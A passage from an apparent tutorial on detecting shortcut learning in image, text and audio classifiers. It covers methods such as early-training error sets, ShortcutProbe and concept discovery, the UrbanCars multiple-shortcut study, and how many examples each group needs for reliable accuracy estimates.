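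The set of examples that the first network gets wrong also can't replace the groups in a test, because the network's accuracy on that set is zero whatever it learned. The set can be a source of ideas, which then need testing on other data.

The second network did well when the first had trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data, and worse outside that range. Liu and colleagues chose the settings using validation pictures with known groups. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training.

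Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, look at outputs instead of errors. They cluster the network's outputs within each class during the first few passes. For a simplified two-layer network, they prove that the early output for an example is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{n_c}{n}\,\|v_c\|^2+\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}\,\|v_s\|^2 ,$$

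where $n_c$ is the size of the example's class $c$, $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ count the examples with its shortcut value in its own class and in the other class, and $v_c$ and $v_s$ are the core and shortcut features. In the thousand-bird set, with both features at strength 1, a waterbird on water gets 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.95 and a waterbird on land gets 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05. If the background matched only 60% of the time, the values would be 0.60 and 0.40, and ordinary variation between pictures could hide the gap.

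### When the guess goes wrong

These methods depend on the network learning the shortcut clearly before the core feature. *Complexity Matters* tested them on artificial tasks, some of which didn't meet this condition. Both methods found the conflicting examples when the shortcut was much simpler than the core feature. But when the network learned the two features together, the overlap between the guessed and true sets of conflicting examples (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) stayed below 0.5, and giving the guessed examples extra weight didn't improve worst-group accuracy. The paper argues that standard benchmarks hide this problem because their shortcuts are unusually simple.

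A guess with low overlap can still be useful. The error set in the table scores only about 0.3 on the same measure, yet it raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points. The lack of improvement is therefore stronger evidence of failure than the low overlap.

Hard or mislabelled examples cause a different problem, because they have high loss regardless of the shortcut. *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (2022) added wrong labels to biased training sets. As the share of wrong labels grew, the methods that emphasise difficult examples did worse than ordinary training, except for one that used entropy instead. The mislabelled towhees in Waterbirds could cause the same problem for these methods, because a mislabelled towhee in a forest would look like a conflicting example.

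A training method that relies on groups can also fail when those groups mix aligned and conflicting examples. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes an earlier study in which Group DRO failed for this reason.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) tests a fully trained network, so there is no need to choose a moment early in training. The method blurs each training picture and checks whether the network changes its answer. On Waterbirds, the answer changed for about 70% of pictures in each conflicting group (landbirds on water and waterbirds on land), compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Of the 462 pictures flagged, 169 were from the conflicting groups.

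Kumar explains this by saying that the network memorises conflicting pictures one by one, so its fits to them break easily. But blurring also removes the bird's details and leaves the background's broad colours, so it would flip the same answers even in a network that had memorised nothing. If that is why the answers flip, the method works on Waterbirds because the shortcut there is coarse. If the shortcut were a fine texture, blurring would remove it and might flip the aligned examples instead. The evidence comes from one training run on one dataset.

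### What confident mistakes have in common

In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) look for the shortcut inside the network. They reason that pictures from different classes that get the same prediction probably share a feature that doesn't define the class. For example, a landbird and a waterbird both pictured on water and classified as "waterbird" share the water background.

The method takes held-out examples and keeps those with confident predictions. Let $v$ be an example's activations just before the final layer. The method learns a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix $A$, and keeps only the part of $v$ that lies along them:

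$$s = A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top v.$$

It chooses $A$ so that the final layer, given only $s$, makes the shared prediction for both the correctly and the incorrectly classified examples. It then refits the final layer to classify well from $v$ and badly from $s$. Held-out data are essential. The method barely helped when the researchers used Waterbirds training pictures instead, because the network classified most of them correctly and there were few mistakes to compare.

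Worst-group accuracy rose from 80.3% to 90.8% on Waterbirds and from 45.6% to 83.4% on CelebA, without any group labels. These gains don't prove that the directions represent the background or gender, since random directions also gave some improvement. The assumption can also fail. A network may confuse two birds because their beaks are alike, and the shared feature is then part of the core concept.

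The directions also come without descriptions of what they represent. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), which looks for shortcut directions in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, has the same limitation. It suggests that a subject expert inspect the leading directions and judge whether to remove them. Its mathematical guarantee does not cover natural correlations.

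### Putting a name to the shortcut

*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a method for explaining a classifier's answers in words. The method silences or masks short segments of a recording to find which ones most affect the answer, and keeps the top tenth. Six audio-language models describe what remains. A language model then extracts the sounds that recur across 30 recordings of a class, and a sound counts if at least three of the six models agree on it.

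To test this, they paired five target sounds with context sounds. For each pair, they trained one classifier on recordings where the context always accompanied the target, and a clean classifier on recordings without the context. They judged that a classifier had learned the shortcut if its recall, averaged over target and other sounds, was significantly lower when the test recordings lacked the context.

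| Target and context | Drop without context, biased classifier | Same drop, clean classifier | Context-related sound found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.08 | −0.10 | "Laughter" |
| Bird, wind | 0.18 | 0.08 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Car, male speech | 0.13 | 0.01 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.27 | 0.00 | "Speaking" |
| Dog, clock | −0.01 | −0.04 | None |

By this criterion, the classifiers learned every shortcut except the clock. The method named three of the four clearly, but described wind only as a continuous sound. The clean classifiers' results suggest a correction to the criterion. Bird recordings without wind were harder even for a classifier that had never trained on the pairing, so perhaps half of the 0.18 drop comes from the recordings rather than the shortcut. For applause, the recordings without laughter were easier, so the shortcut probably matters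 more than the drop suggests.

The method reported none of the planted context sounds for any clean classifier, so by that standard there were no false alarms. But for the clean applause classifier it also reported "Beep", "Explosion" and "Crowd Noise", and "Beep" had more agreement than "Applause". Bolaños and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 recordings did have crowd-related labels, and they think the beeps were music cut short and the explosions were misheard applause. Someone who didn't know which sounds the researchers had planted would have had to investigate all three labels.

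### Two shortcuts at once

Real data often contain more than one shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the image dataset UrbanCars to study this. Each picture shows an urban car (such as a sedan) or a country car (such as a truck) against a street or rural background, with an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow beside it. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car's type 95% of the time, independently of each other.

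Three two-valued features make eight groups. Both cues match the car in 90.25% of training pictures, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or 25 pictures in 10,000. A third such cue would double the number of groups and leave about one picture in 10,000 with every cue wrong.

An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 was 97.6% accurate on data like the training set. Accuracy was 82.3% when only the background conflicted with the car, 86.4% when only the object did, and 28.4% when both did. Testing one cue at a time would have missed most of this drop in accuracy. The network's predictions match a majority vote of car, background and object about 85% of the time and the ground truth about 74% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of car and with the four combinations of matching and conflicting cues weighted equally.

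Correcting for one cue made the network rely more on the other. The table shows how far accuracy fell below its level on data like the training set.

| Training method | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labelled | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labelled | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labelled | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

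This is likely because the unlabelled cue, the object, still predicts the car type 95% of the time, so a network that can't benefit from using the background gains more from using the object. Worst-group accuracy doesn't show this shift to the object. With only the background labelled, accuracy rose from about 29% to 40% on images where both cues conflicted with the car type, but fell from about 87% to 69% on images where only the object did.

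Guessing the groups from a first network's errors has the same problem, and which cue it corrects depends on when that network stops training. After one pass through the data, the network's answers matched the background for 82.6% of balanced validation pictures and the object for 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When Li, Evtimov and colleagues applied the method of Liu and colleagues after one pass, the drop for a conflicting background shrank to 8.1 points, but the drop for a conflicting object grew to 13.3. After two passes, the pattern reversed, with drops of 23.3 points for the background and 5.3 for the object.

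### How many conflicting examples are enough

Once a candidate shortcut has a name, researchers can return to the four-group table, provided they have enough conflicting examples. For a 95% margin of $m$ around a share $p$, a group needs about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

examples.

| Margin | Share near 50% | Share near 90% |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 35 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 139 |
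| ±3 points | 1,068 | 385 |

About 100 examples per group are enough for a rough picture, and about 400 for most comparisons. The number needed to tell which class has the majority in a group depends on how close the observed share is to 50%, because the interval has to exclude 50%. An observed share of 40% takes 93 examples, and 45% takes 381. The 47.2% that Lim and colleagues found for waterbirds on land takes about 1,220, nearly twice as many as the test set has. A new test should have roughly double these numbers, because with the minimum the interval has only about an even chance of excluding 50%.

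Comparing two groups takes more examples than making a rough estimate for one. Each group needs about 300 examples to give an 80% chance of detecting the hypothetical difference between 15% and 7% at UNMASK's threshold.

In Ravuru and Srivastava's MNLI test, accuracy is lowest on neutral pairs with a negation word. This group has only 87 examples, so each one changes the group's accuracy by more than a percentage point. Three training methods tied at 77.01% for RoBERTa because each got an average of 67 of the 87 right. The margin of error on that figure is almost 9 points, so the tie is weak evidence that the methods are equally good.

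Drawing examples at random is an expensive way to fill small groups. In the thousand-bird set, each conflicting group makes up 2.5% of the pictures, so collecting 385 waterbirds on land would take about 15,400 random pictures. Collecting 385 urban cars with both cues wrong would take about 308,000. Constructing the pictures is cheaper, and Waterbirds and UrbanCars were both built this way. For text, a researcher can run a cue detector over a large unlabelled collection and pay people to label only the examples that have the cue.

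The formula is unreliable for very small groups with shares near 0% or 100%. If a network makes no mistakes on 30 examples, its true error rate could still be about 10%. The formula also requires independent examples, so 385 pictures made by pasting the same ten birds onto different backgrounds would provide much less information than pictures of 385 different birds.
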